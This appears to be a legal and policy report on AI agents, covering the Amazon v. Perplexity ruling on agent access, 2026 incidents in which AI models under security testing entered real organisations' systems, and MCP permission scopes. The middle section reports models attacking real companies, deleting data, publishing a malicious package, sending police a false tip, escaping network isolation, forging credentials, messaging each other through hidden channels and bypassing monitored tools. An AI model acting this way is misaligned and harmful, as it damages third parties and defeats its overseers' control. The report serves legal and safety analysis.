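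Amazon's customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had not, and Judge Chesney held that Amazon's permission was the one that mattered. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the same appeal court, the Ninth Circuit. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users for inviting others and caused messages to go to their friends inside Facebook. Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop. Power Ventures carried on, and the court held it liable under the CFAA for what it did after the letter.

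In that case, the judges compared the users' consent to letting a friend use one's computer. They accepted that Power Ventures could at first reasonably have taken that consent as permission to enter Facebook's computers, but held that it was no longer enough once Facebook had refused. Kaba's letter quotes the sentence most useful to Amazon, that once permission is revoked, "technological gamesmanship" will not excuse liability.

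The parallel with Comet is close. Amazon had refused more than once and had put up a barrier that it says Perplexity evaded within a day. If Perplexity was in the same position as Power Ventures, its users' consent would not be a defence. But Judge Chesney, in her short order, assumed that Perplexity itself was accessing Amazon. Guest blogger Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, criticises her for ignoring what was new about the case, that an agent was acting on its users' instructions.

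### The appeal: who "accesses" the website

As the appeal judges tried out comparisons at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has entered Amazon's computers. Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, whereas the Assistant navigates the site by itself and, by Perplexity's own description, "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon argued that this behaviour should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct it.

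The three judges ruled for Perplexity on 4 August. They began with the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court has described as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database. Under that description, the Assistant, Perplexity or the user might have accessed Amazon's computers.

Judge Smith ruled out the Assistant because the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that word refers to a person. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". A comment in the Restatement of Agency likewise treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. But his reading does not help Perplexity much, because the definition of "whoever" he cites expressly includes companies.

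The decisive question was whether Perplexity or the user accesses Amazon's computers. Judge Smith concluded that the user does, "with the help of the Assistant". Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but he held that doing so does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers.

Judge Smith gave less argument for this step than it needs. Suppose a criminal secretly controls a stranger's laptop and uses it to log in to a bank. Only the laptop contacts the bank, but the criminal has clearly accessed the bank's computers. Comet is different because its user wants the task done. The user's direction must therefore matter as well as the route the data takes, but the judge does not explain how much weight each has.

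Judge Smith's discussion of *Power Ventures* is also brief. He writes that the two cases differ in "several respects" but numbers only one, which is that the earlier court had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook. The other precedent the companies debated was *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a district court found no CFAA liability for a browser extension that passively recorded what users saw on Facebook. Judge Smith thought the Assistant did more than record passively.

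The ruling leaves in place the *Power Ventures* rule that users' consent cannot override a website owner's refusal when a company accesses the site. But the judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, because they decided that it had probably not accessed Amazon. Amazon's most damaging allegations, the disguise and the overnight update, mattered mainly to the question of authorisation.

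### The rule of lenity and the limits of the ruling

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule also applies in civil cases under the CFAA, because the same words define the crime. If Perplexity were illegally entering Amazon's computers, a shopper who asked the Assistant for printer paper might be guilty of conspiracy or aiding the offence. Judge Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose ordinary users to criminal liability in this way.

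Amazon's claim under California's CDAFA failed for the same reason, but the ruling is less convincing here. The CDAFA covers anyone who causes access, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. An instruction from Perplexity's servers to click on a product arguably does that. Judge Smith replied that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person is the user. But he does not explain why the user and Perplexity could not both have caused the access.

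The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's witnesses said that the Assistant "may not" choose the best price or delivery method, which does not show that customers would leave. Only one of the security risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

The ruling concerns only "access" under the two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence then before the court. Judge Smith said it creates no general law for AI agents and does not address whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims. Because the appeal was about a preliminary injunction, the court found only that Amazon will probably lose on its anti-hacking claims.

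Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that their ruling should not "occupy the field" where there was so little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

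### Would a different design change the result?

A developer who wants to rely on the ruling needs to know which facts it depends on. The opinion does not decide any of the following variations on those facts.

**The agent runs on the developer's servers.** Many agents use a browser in a data centre so they can keep working when the user's laptop is closed. If Comet had worked this way, Perplexity's computers would have contacted Amazon's directly, and the fact that Judge Smith stressed most would not have been true. The law firm Cooley warns developers in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* that agents carry more risk if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay.

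The developer could still argue that the shopper, not the developer, is the one accessing the site. In a comment below McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, cites the *Cablevision* case, about a service that recorded television programmes for its customers. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Telling a remote agent to buy paper is somewhat like pressing that button. But *Cablevision* was a copyright case, and a court applying the CFAA would probably find *Power Ventures* closer.

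**The developer uses its own accounts.** Amazon says "Buy with Pro" worked this way in 2024. It would be very hard to argue that only the user had entered Amazon's computers, since the user might not have an Amazon account.

**The agent acts on a schedule.** Suppose a user tells Comet to order coffee from Amazon on the first of every month, and it does so while the user is asleep. The request still comes from the user's computer, and the user chose the shop, the product and the date. A court could easily treat this as the user's access, much as a person who sets a timer on a heater has turned the heater on. The argument is weaker when the instruction is older and vaguer. If the user said "keep the kitchen stocked" a year ago and has forgotten about it, a court might doubt that the user directed a particular visit. Judge Smith described an Assistant that relies on direction from the user,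 but he had no reason to say how recent or specific that direction must be.

**The agent chooses the website.** A user might ask for the cheapest printer paper without naming a shop, and the agent might go to Amazon. The CFAA requires intentional access, and this user did not specifically intend to visit Amazon. A court could find that the user intended to visit whatever shops the search required. If it did not, and also found that the developer had not accessed the site, the CFAA might apply to nobody, because the agent is not a person. Judges would be reluctant to accept that gap, particularly when an agent accesses a system that no user asked it to use.

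**The developer controls the agent more closely.** Judge Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry" to Amazon's servers. A developer that told its agent to collect Amazon prices for the developer's own use while customers shopped would risk that finding. Cooley reads the opinion as also leaving room for liability when an agent has greater autonomy, but this is less clear from the text, which mentions control by the company. An agent that acts more independently of its user is not necessarily under closer control by its developer.

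Goldman expects courts to examine closely what each developer does to help its users, and he calls the line between supplying a tool and becoming the legal actor "undefined and currently invisible". He thinks this would lead to inconsistent judgments and high defence costs. For a small developer, those costs could matter as much as the result.

Where the office purchasing agent runs can affect who is legally exposed, even if its capabilities and purchases stay the same. Suppose a supplier's website bans agents. If the agent runs on the firm's own computers, the firm is probably the one accessing the site. If it runs on the software company's servers, a letter from the supplier could put the software company in the position of Power Ventures, whatever the firm had agreed to.

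### Control of a website or choice of a tool

Amazon owns the store and pays for its servers, and other businesses can usually choose their intermediaries, so its case does not depend on showing that agents are bad shoppers. In its public statement, Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

The security argument is also serious. An agent logged in to a customer's account can see addresses and past orders and can spend money. Kaba cites security researchers who found that Comet would open an obvious phishing email, visit the malicious site and ask its user for bank details. If the agent presents itself as Chrome, Amazon cannot tell whether it is dealing with the customer or with an agent that a criminal has tricked. Asking agents to identify themselves seems a small demand given that risk.

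Perplexity's supporters can point out that customers already have permission to use Amazon's site. Shoppers don't need Amazon's approval to use a particular browser, or a screen reader if they are blind, and on this view an agent is one more tool for using one's own account. Amazon also has commercial reasons to object. It launched its own AI agents in 2025, and a customer's agent may ignore the ads on its site. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon wants to promote its own tools and "bombard" users with ads. Amazon disputes that advertising is its main concern.

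The law Amazon sued under strengthens Perplexity's side. If an owner's refusal were enough to make an agent's visit a federal crime, every website owner could in effect write part of the criminal law. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, as the institute explains in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

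The CFAA's only test is whether access was authorised. It therefore cannot produce a compromise in which agents identify themselves and websites can block those that prove unsafe but not those that merely skip the advertisements. At present, if the Assistant identified itself, Amazon could block it for any reason, so Perplexity has a strong incentive not to identify it. Goldman sees good arguments on both sides. Website owners need the power to keep out hostile visitors, but they will also claim more power than they need.

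### Where liability goes next

The ruling moves the dispute towards contract law. In a footnote, Judge Smith wrote that the ruling does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon's Conditions of Use, which its customers have agreed to, require agents to identify themselves.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's personal agent, Muse, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that passwords are kept in secure storage and that Muse cannot see them.

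The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin describes it as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that the account of how Comet works was materially wrong, it may also be able to revive the anti-hacking claims, because Judge Smith limited his ruling to the evidence he had.

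To win a contract claim against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity agreed to its conditions, as customers did when they opened their accounts. Amazon might instead sue Perplexity in tort, either for inducing customers to break their contracts or for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property. In California, trespass to chattels generally requires some harm to the computer system, and a few extra page requests would hardly slow Amazon's servers.

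Goldman points to an older case in which a website won against a software supplier. In 2007 Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers ran the software and RMG helped disguise their requests by relaying them through its own IP addresses. Ticketmaster succeeded on several legal theories. Perplexity's alleged disguise of Comet had little effect on the question of access, but it could matter much more in claims like Ticketmaster's.

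The judges wanted to protect users from criminal liability as Perplexity's accomplices, but their ruling also treats users as the ones who access Amazon. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring anti-hacking claims against them directly. Such a claim would probably fail against an ordinary customer who only broke Amazon's conditions of use, because the Supreme Court has read the ban on exceeding authorised access narrowly. A customer would have a much weaker defence if Amazon had closed their account and they sent an agent back in through a new one.

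For most users, the realistic risk is losing the account. Amazon has little reason to sue a shopper over a pack of printer paper when it can easily block the agent or suspend the customer. A business has more to lose. If the purchasing firm orders half its supplies through one website and its agent breaks that site's terms, the supplier could cut the firm off without going to court. The firm should check its main suppliers' terms before it lets the agent log in, and its contract with the software company should settle who pays if a supplier objects.

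## Security tests of 2026 in which agents entered real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their AI models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests. In October, Anthropic said its models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including a police site in Philadelphia.

Nobody asked the agents in these tests to enter real systems, whereas a shopper had requested each visit in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. American anti-hacking law requires intent, so it is poorly suited to these intrusions. Negligence law is better suited, but it may not cover the affected companies' losses.

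### What the developers disclosed

To decide what safeguards a model needs, developers test how well it can break into computers. In a "capture the flag" test, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from another machine. Testers often switch off the public product's safeguards because they would conceal what the model can do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left the internet connected. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, and Anthropic's September assessment covers all four:

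- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the company was real.
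- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, but by September it had changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding clearer signs that the targets were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that should have stopped them and had pursued their tasks recklessly, although it found no sign that they tried to hide anything or had goals beyond the assigned task.

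Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

OpenAI's agents gained internet access that the company had tried to block. They were supposed to work separately, but they also found a way to leave one another messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July, while looking for answers to a test, they entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and then the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI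 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

According to Axios, Meta also reported intrusions during pre-release testing. Google confirmed similar events, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious events. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved killing and sent the Philadelphia police a tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip, dated 18 July, among the website's spam.

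Another test model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the department processed none of them.

### Intended permissions and actual reach

The table compares what the testers meant to allow with what happened.

| Test | What the testers meant to allow | What the agents did |
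|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | Attacks on fictional machines, without internet access | Attacked real systems over a connection left open by mistake |
| AISI's test | A simulated exercise, with internet access | Took actions that affected real people and organisations |
| OpenAI's test | Separate work, without internet access | Got online, shared findings and entered other companies' systems |
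| Anthropic's web page test | Harmless example tasks | Sent the police a false tip |

An assessor completing Singapore's ARC form for OpenAI's agents from the design documents would have ticked "Code Execution" but left "Internet and Search Access" and "Agent Delegation" blank. The form would have missed capabilities that the agents had but OpenAI had not intended. ARC makes unauthorised escalation a baseline risk for every agent, but an assessor who trusted the isolation would probably have rated it unlikely.

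The British scale would have been no better at identifying the danger. Anthropic's runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work without human intervention, so an assessor could have rated the agents as highly autonomous. But they would have been just as autonomous in a properly sealed environment, where they could not have harmed anyone outside it.

Trying to load a web page from inside Anthropic's test environment would have revealed the open connection. The same check at OpenAI in early May might have found nothing. OpenAI's agents got online later by exploiting flaws in the company's own systems, so OpenAI needed to keep monitoring what they could reach.

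The police tip resulted from an incomplete list of prohibitions. The instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal details and sending anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". A technical control that let the agent read pages but not send anything would have prevented the tip, even if no one had thought of police forms.

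The office purchasing agent needs the same kind of check, because an agent can gain access during a task without anybody clicking "allow". Even if its settings show no access to the ledger until a clerk grants it, the firm should try to open the ledger from the agent's own account and record what happens.

### Who accessed the systems, and who intended to?

The Ninth Circuit held in August that when a shopper uses Perplexity's agent, it is probably the shopper who accesses Amazon. The same reasoning suggests that the developers accessed the systems in the test incidents, since Anthropic and OpenAI both built the models and set them to work, and neither can say that a customer was the user. Irregular's part in Anthropic's tests complicates the question, and in the British test the most likely "user" is AISI.

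Intent is much harder to establish. The CFAA punishes *intentional* access without authorisation. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate committee explained in its report that it did not want to punish mistaken, inadvertent or careless access. Anthropic's staff intended their models to break into fictional machines, which they were entitled to attack, and thought the models could not reach any others.

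A tester who attacks a practice machine has no wrongful intent to carry over to the real target. A claimant might argue that intent carries over as it does when a gunman aims at one person and hits another, but the gunman meant to commit a crime.

The claimant could instead cite the model's own reasoning. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued, assuming the company was part of the exercise. If a human employee had broken into a system knowing that the employer had no permission, a court could normally attribute that knowledge to the employer. A court would struggle to do the same with a program, because the law treats programs as tools. Even if it did attribute the model's reasoning to Anthropic, that reasoning included the mistaken belief that the attack was allowed.

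The gap does not cover a developer whose staff learn that an agent is inside a real company and let it continue, because from then on they intend the access. OpenAI's case is closer to this than Anthropic's, because an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. But OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp its significance. Resuming the tests may have been careless, but that is very different from intending to enter Hugging Face.

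One provision of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally gained unauthorised access. The Act also expressly bars civil claims under it for negligent software design. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is similarly limited, since its basic offence requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised.

Laws against false reports and visa fraud fit the false tip and the visa applications better than anti-hacking law does, because the police and the State Department invite the public to use those forms. But these laws, too, generally require someone to know that the statement is false, and nobody at Anthropic knew that the model was making the statements. The White House nevertheless called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems.

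### Could the affected companies sue for negligence?

Negligence does not require intent. An affected company would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and acted carelessly, that the harm was foreseeable, and that the law compensates its kind of loss.

Carelessness may be the easiest part to prove against Anthropic. A claimant could quote in court from its July report, which lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet, monitoring the tests live and reading the records more thoroughly. With runs lasting ten hours or more, a live monitor would have had time to work. The later improvements described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) would be less useful to the claimant, because American courts generally do not accept repairs made after an accident as proof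 of earlier negligence.

The open internet connection is a safer basis for a claim than the missing instructions about targets, because Anthropic itself believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. None of its prompts specified which systems the model could attack, and in July the company thought that a clear statement would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its September experiments support this for Opus 4.7, which was much less likely to proceed after seeing hints that it lacked authorisation. They give less reason to think that a clear statement would have stopped Mythos 5.

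Foreseeability is a stronger point against OpenAI than against Anthropic. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. After they caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were online again. OpenAI could argue that nobody had connected these events, but a court would ask what a reasonably careful company would have understood from them. Anthropic had less warning, though it had described milder recklessness in earlier models. Any developer that made the same mistake after July 2026 would find it very hard to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

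The main obstacle to a negligence claim over an intrusion is the type of loss. The company typically pays investigators, replaces credentials and warns its customers. These are purely financial losses, which American negligence law often does not cover. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income after a gas leak near Los Angeles, because they had suffered no injury or property damage and had no special relationship with the gas company.

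A company has a stronger negligence claim if an agent deleted its records than if the agent copied them, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property. Suppose the company that Opus 4.7 attacked spent $200,000 on an investigation and $30,000 on restoring the deleted records. It might recover only the $30,000 in negligence. The CFAA would count both sums as loss, but it requires intent, which the developer lacked here. The affected companies could therefore be unable to recover their full losses under either law.

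Hugging Face is probably the best placed to document its costs. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's 23-page account of the intrusion. The Philadelphia police would have almost nothing to claim for a tip that went to spam.

A developer would also blame the victims' security. Anthropic says that its models got in by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords. If a California jury found a victim 40% responsible, the victim's damages would be reduced by 40%. The developer and any outside testing company would then divide the rest, probably according to their contract. Anthropic has said that it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that statement is about engineering and does not commit the company to pay.

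### Did anyone have to report the incidents?

Three recent laws require AI developers to report some incidents to the authorities. Few of the 2026 events fit them well.

| Law | Main deadline | Does it cover the 2026 incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Probably not, though OpenAI's case is arguable |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No: it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
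| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Uncertain; the theft of personal data is the strongest case |

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same is true of loss of control of a model. A third kind covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. None of the disclosed events came near these thresholds.

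In the remaining kind of incident, a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents, so they probably do not qualify.

OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials and used hidden channels, and some of this began in training rather than in a security test. Whether it showed enough additional risk to trigger the reporting duty in California's SB 53 is debatable, but OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". If the duty applied, OpenAI had until early August to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. It announced its involvement on 21 July, two days after its monitoring detected the incident, but a public announcement does not count as a report to that office.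 SB 53 exempts such reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline, but its definition of a critical safety incident is close to California's, so it would probably have excluded most of these events even if it had been in force. The bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader and would have fitted the intrusions far better, because it covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" where this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

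EU law requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents include death, serious damage to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Opus 4.7's bulk download of user data might count as such a breach if it included Europeans' data. The voluntary code of practice adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

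But the AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. It does cover testing "in real world conditions", though lawyers could argue over whether that includes a test that reached the real world by accident. OpenAI's main model in the incident was for internal use only, which makes the Act harder to apply to its case. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers of these models to manage risks throughout development, which supports a wider reading of the Act.

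The companies that the agents broke into may have had to report the breaches themselves, because data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds personal data to notify regulators or customers, even if an outsider caused the breach. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, which dated back as far as April. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations it could reach on 27 July, so most of the delay came from its failure to detect the incidents sooner.

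### What has followed

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the incidents involving government websites, the White House's task force on advanced AI told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, Curi and colleagues report. The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, said this was "not optional", but it cited no statute and named no penalty, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused. Anthropic had found the incidents in late September and told the Philadelphia police on 7 October. The police criticised the company for taking more than two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

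The most detailed outside inquiries are private. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group, published a report on OpenAI's models in August. METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to test records and permission to interview employees. Such inquiries can establish what happened but cannot compel evidence or award damages.

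There appears to be no public record of a lawsuit by an affected organisation, criminal charges, or a fine under any of the three reporting laws. The affected organisations may not have sued because it is doubtful that they could recover their investigation costs, or because Anthropic offered to help the affected companies repair the damage. Some may also not know that they have a claim. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 systems, and their owners could not easily have traced it to a test at Anthropic before the company published its report.

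## The Model Context Protocol: permissions gained during a task

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. An agent that uses MCP can ask for more access in the middle of a task, whereas OpenAI's test agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the company's systems. Such requests are the most orderly form of runtime scope expansion. The agent's reach can also grow without any request, and the protocol does much less about that.

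MCP dates from late 2024. A company that wants agents to use its software sets up an MCP server, which Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) likens to the interfaces through which ordinary programs exchange data. The agent's software includes an MCP client, which connects to the server and calls its tools. The protocol originally connected a single application, such as Claude Desktop, to a program on the same computer (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). It now also connects agents to services across the internet, and those services need to check what each agent is allowed to do.

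MCP relies on OAuth for authorisation. OAuth is the standard behind the screens where users choose whether an app may see their calendar. It lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The program receives an access token, a string of characters that it sends with every request. Each token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "invoices:read". An authorisation server issues the tokens. The company that runs the MCP server may also run the authorisation server, or someone else may run it.

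### How an agent gets a wider permission

Suppose the purchasing firm's accounts software has an MCP server, and the agent holds a token with the scope "invoices:read". An invoice arrives that matches no order, so the agent tries to look up earlier payments in the ledger. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the exchange would go as follows:

1. The agent's client calls the ledger tool and sends its token.
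2. The server finds that the token lacks "ledger:read". It refuses the call with the error "insufficient_scope" and lists the scopes that the call needs.
3. The client adds those scopes to the ones it requested earlier, so it now asks for "invoices:read" and "ledger:read" together.
4. The client opens a page from the authorisation server in a browser, where a clerk sees the request and clicks "allow".
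5. The authorisation server sends back a code, which the client exchanges for a new token with both scopes.
6. The client repeats the original call, and the server opens the ledger.

Most of these steps are recommendations, and authorisation itself is optional in MCP. Under the specification, developers should also not use this procedure for basic local connections, in which the server runs on the same computer as the agent. Such a server takes its credentials from the computer's settings, so an assistant that uses only local tools may never have to request a wider scope.

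The specification leaves the workings of the authorisation server to whoever runs it, so it does not settle whether the clerk had the power to open the ledger. The firm has to configure the authorisation server so that only the right people can grant that scope. Some agents have their own accounts and do not act for a particular user, so there may be no clerk. When the server refuses such an agent, its client may request the wider token or give up. If the client requests the token, the authorisation server can decide by fixed rules.

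In practice, the request for additional permission may never reach the user. A user's February 2026 bug report, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), describes this problem in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor displayed the error but offered no way to grant the missing scope, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. Having to do this several times gives users a good reason to grant every permission at the start.

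### How long the permission lasts

The specification sets no lifetime for tokens. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, which limit the damage if one leaks. But the authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the client uses to obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. If each access token lasts an hour and the refresh token works for 90 days, one click by the clerk can give the client access to the ledger for 90 days.

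Permissions also accumulate. If the agent later needs to update a supplier's address, its client should request the scope for that along with the two it has already requested, because a new token without the old scopes would interrupt the agent's other work. The procedure has no step for giving up the ledger scope once the agent has checked the invoice.

Someone therefore has to withdraw the permission at the authorisation server. An MCP server that checks tokens without consulting the authorisation server may still accept the old token until it expires. The Model Context Protocol security guide adds that revoking a token with very broad scopes disrupts all the work that depends on it, which gives administrators a reason not to revoke it.

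MCP limits the spread of access by tying each token to a single server, which must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass the tokens it accepts on to another service. A thief who steals the agent's ledger token, for example, cannot use it at the firm's bank.

### Reach that grows without a request

The table compares consent during a task with two other ways in which the purchasing agent's reach could grow.

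| How the reach grows | Example | Does anyone approve it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent during the task | A clerk grants the ledger scope | Yes |
| A broad credential from earlier | The agent changes a supplier's bank details with a token that covers the whole accounts system | No |
| New code | The agent writes a script that emails suppliers directly, so its messages skip the firm's checks | No |

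WorkOS, which sells login software, gives an example of a broad credential. An agent calls a tool that deletes a company's main database. The call goes through because the user granted the scope "admin:write" three hours earlier, when connecting the server. MCP has no standard way for the server to require a person to confirm they are still there before the tool runs. The agent's permissions have not grown, but it has used them for something the user probably never considered.

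MCP itself contributes to broad credentials. If a server's first refusal does not name the required scopes, the client requests every scope the server lists. The security guide justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client cannot know which scopes matter, so the user and the authorisation server should choose. But the guide also warns that users decline requests with long lists of scopes, and describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

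Even a server that follows the guide may request more access than the current call needs. The guide recommends including related scopes that agents often use together, to avoid further interruptions. The clerk who only wanted the agent to check one payment could therefore also grant it access to bank statements.

An agent that can write and run code may not need a new scope to gain a new capability. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that writes its own email function and so bypasses the email tool that its company monitors. The paper treats this as an emerging risk because most business agents cannot run code freely. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) reports a similar gap in tests of a checkpoint that inspects an agent's tool calls. In one agent program, a local component ran commands and returned real files from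 the computer without sending anything through the checkpoint.

Approval at the start of a task covers only what the person approving can foresee. The agent will need the ledger because of an invoice that has not yet arrived. The person who approved a broad token was thinking of connecting the accounts system, not of changing bank details. A user who reads a consent screen about running code learns nothing from it about email. The firm could avoid interruptions by granting every scope in advance, but it would then have a broad credential with all its risks.

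### Judging a sequence of actions

Scopes have a further weakness, which is that a server checks them one call at a time. Kaptein and colleagues argue that many violations exist only in a sequence. Reading a database is harmless by itself, but reading it and then emailing an outsider may leak its contents. They define a policy as a function that a separate program, the policy engine, evaluates before each action. In slightly simplified notation:

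π<sub>j</sub>(A, P, s, Σ) = the probability that action *s* would violate policy *j*

The function has four inputs:

- **A** is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner.
- **P** is the path so far, a record of each completed step with its type, input and output.
- **s** is the action that the agent proposes to take next.
- **Σ** is a record shared by all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data.

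Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not, whatever the agent did before. A prompt instruction makes a bad path less likely but cannot stop one, so it is not a policy in this sense.

Suppose the purchasing firm has promised its suppliers to keep their prices confidential. It lets the agent read email, read the ledger and write to suppliers. The agent then takes three steps:

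1. It reads an email in which supplier A asks what price it has to beat on office chairs.
2. It looks in the ledger and finds that supplier B charges $140.
3. It replies that it needs a quote below $140.

The agent had permission for every step, so access control scores each one 0, but the reply revealed supplier B's price to a competitor.

One policy that Kaptein and colleagues propose would catch this. It scores each outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has read during the task. If the firm rates the ledger 8 out of 10, the reply scores 0.8, and a firm that requires human approval for anything above 0.5 would have a chance to stop it. If the agent had written to supplier A before opening the ledger, when the most sensitive data it had read was rated 2, the message would have scored 0.2 and gone out without approval.

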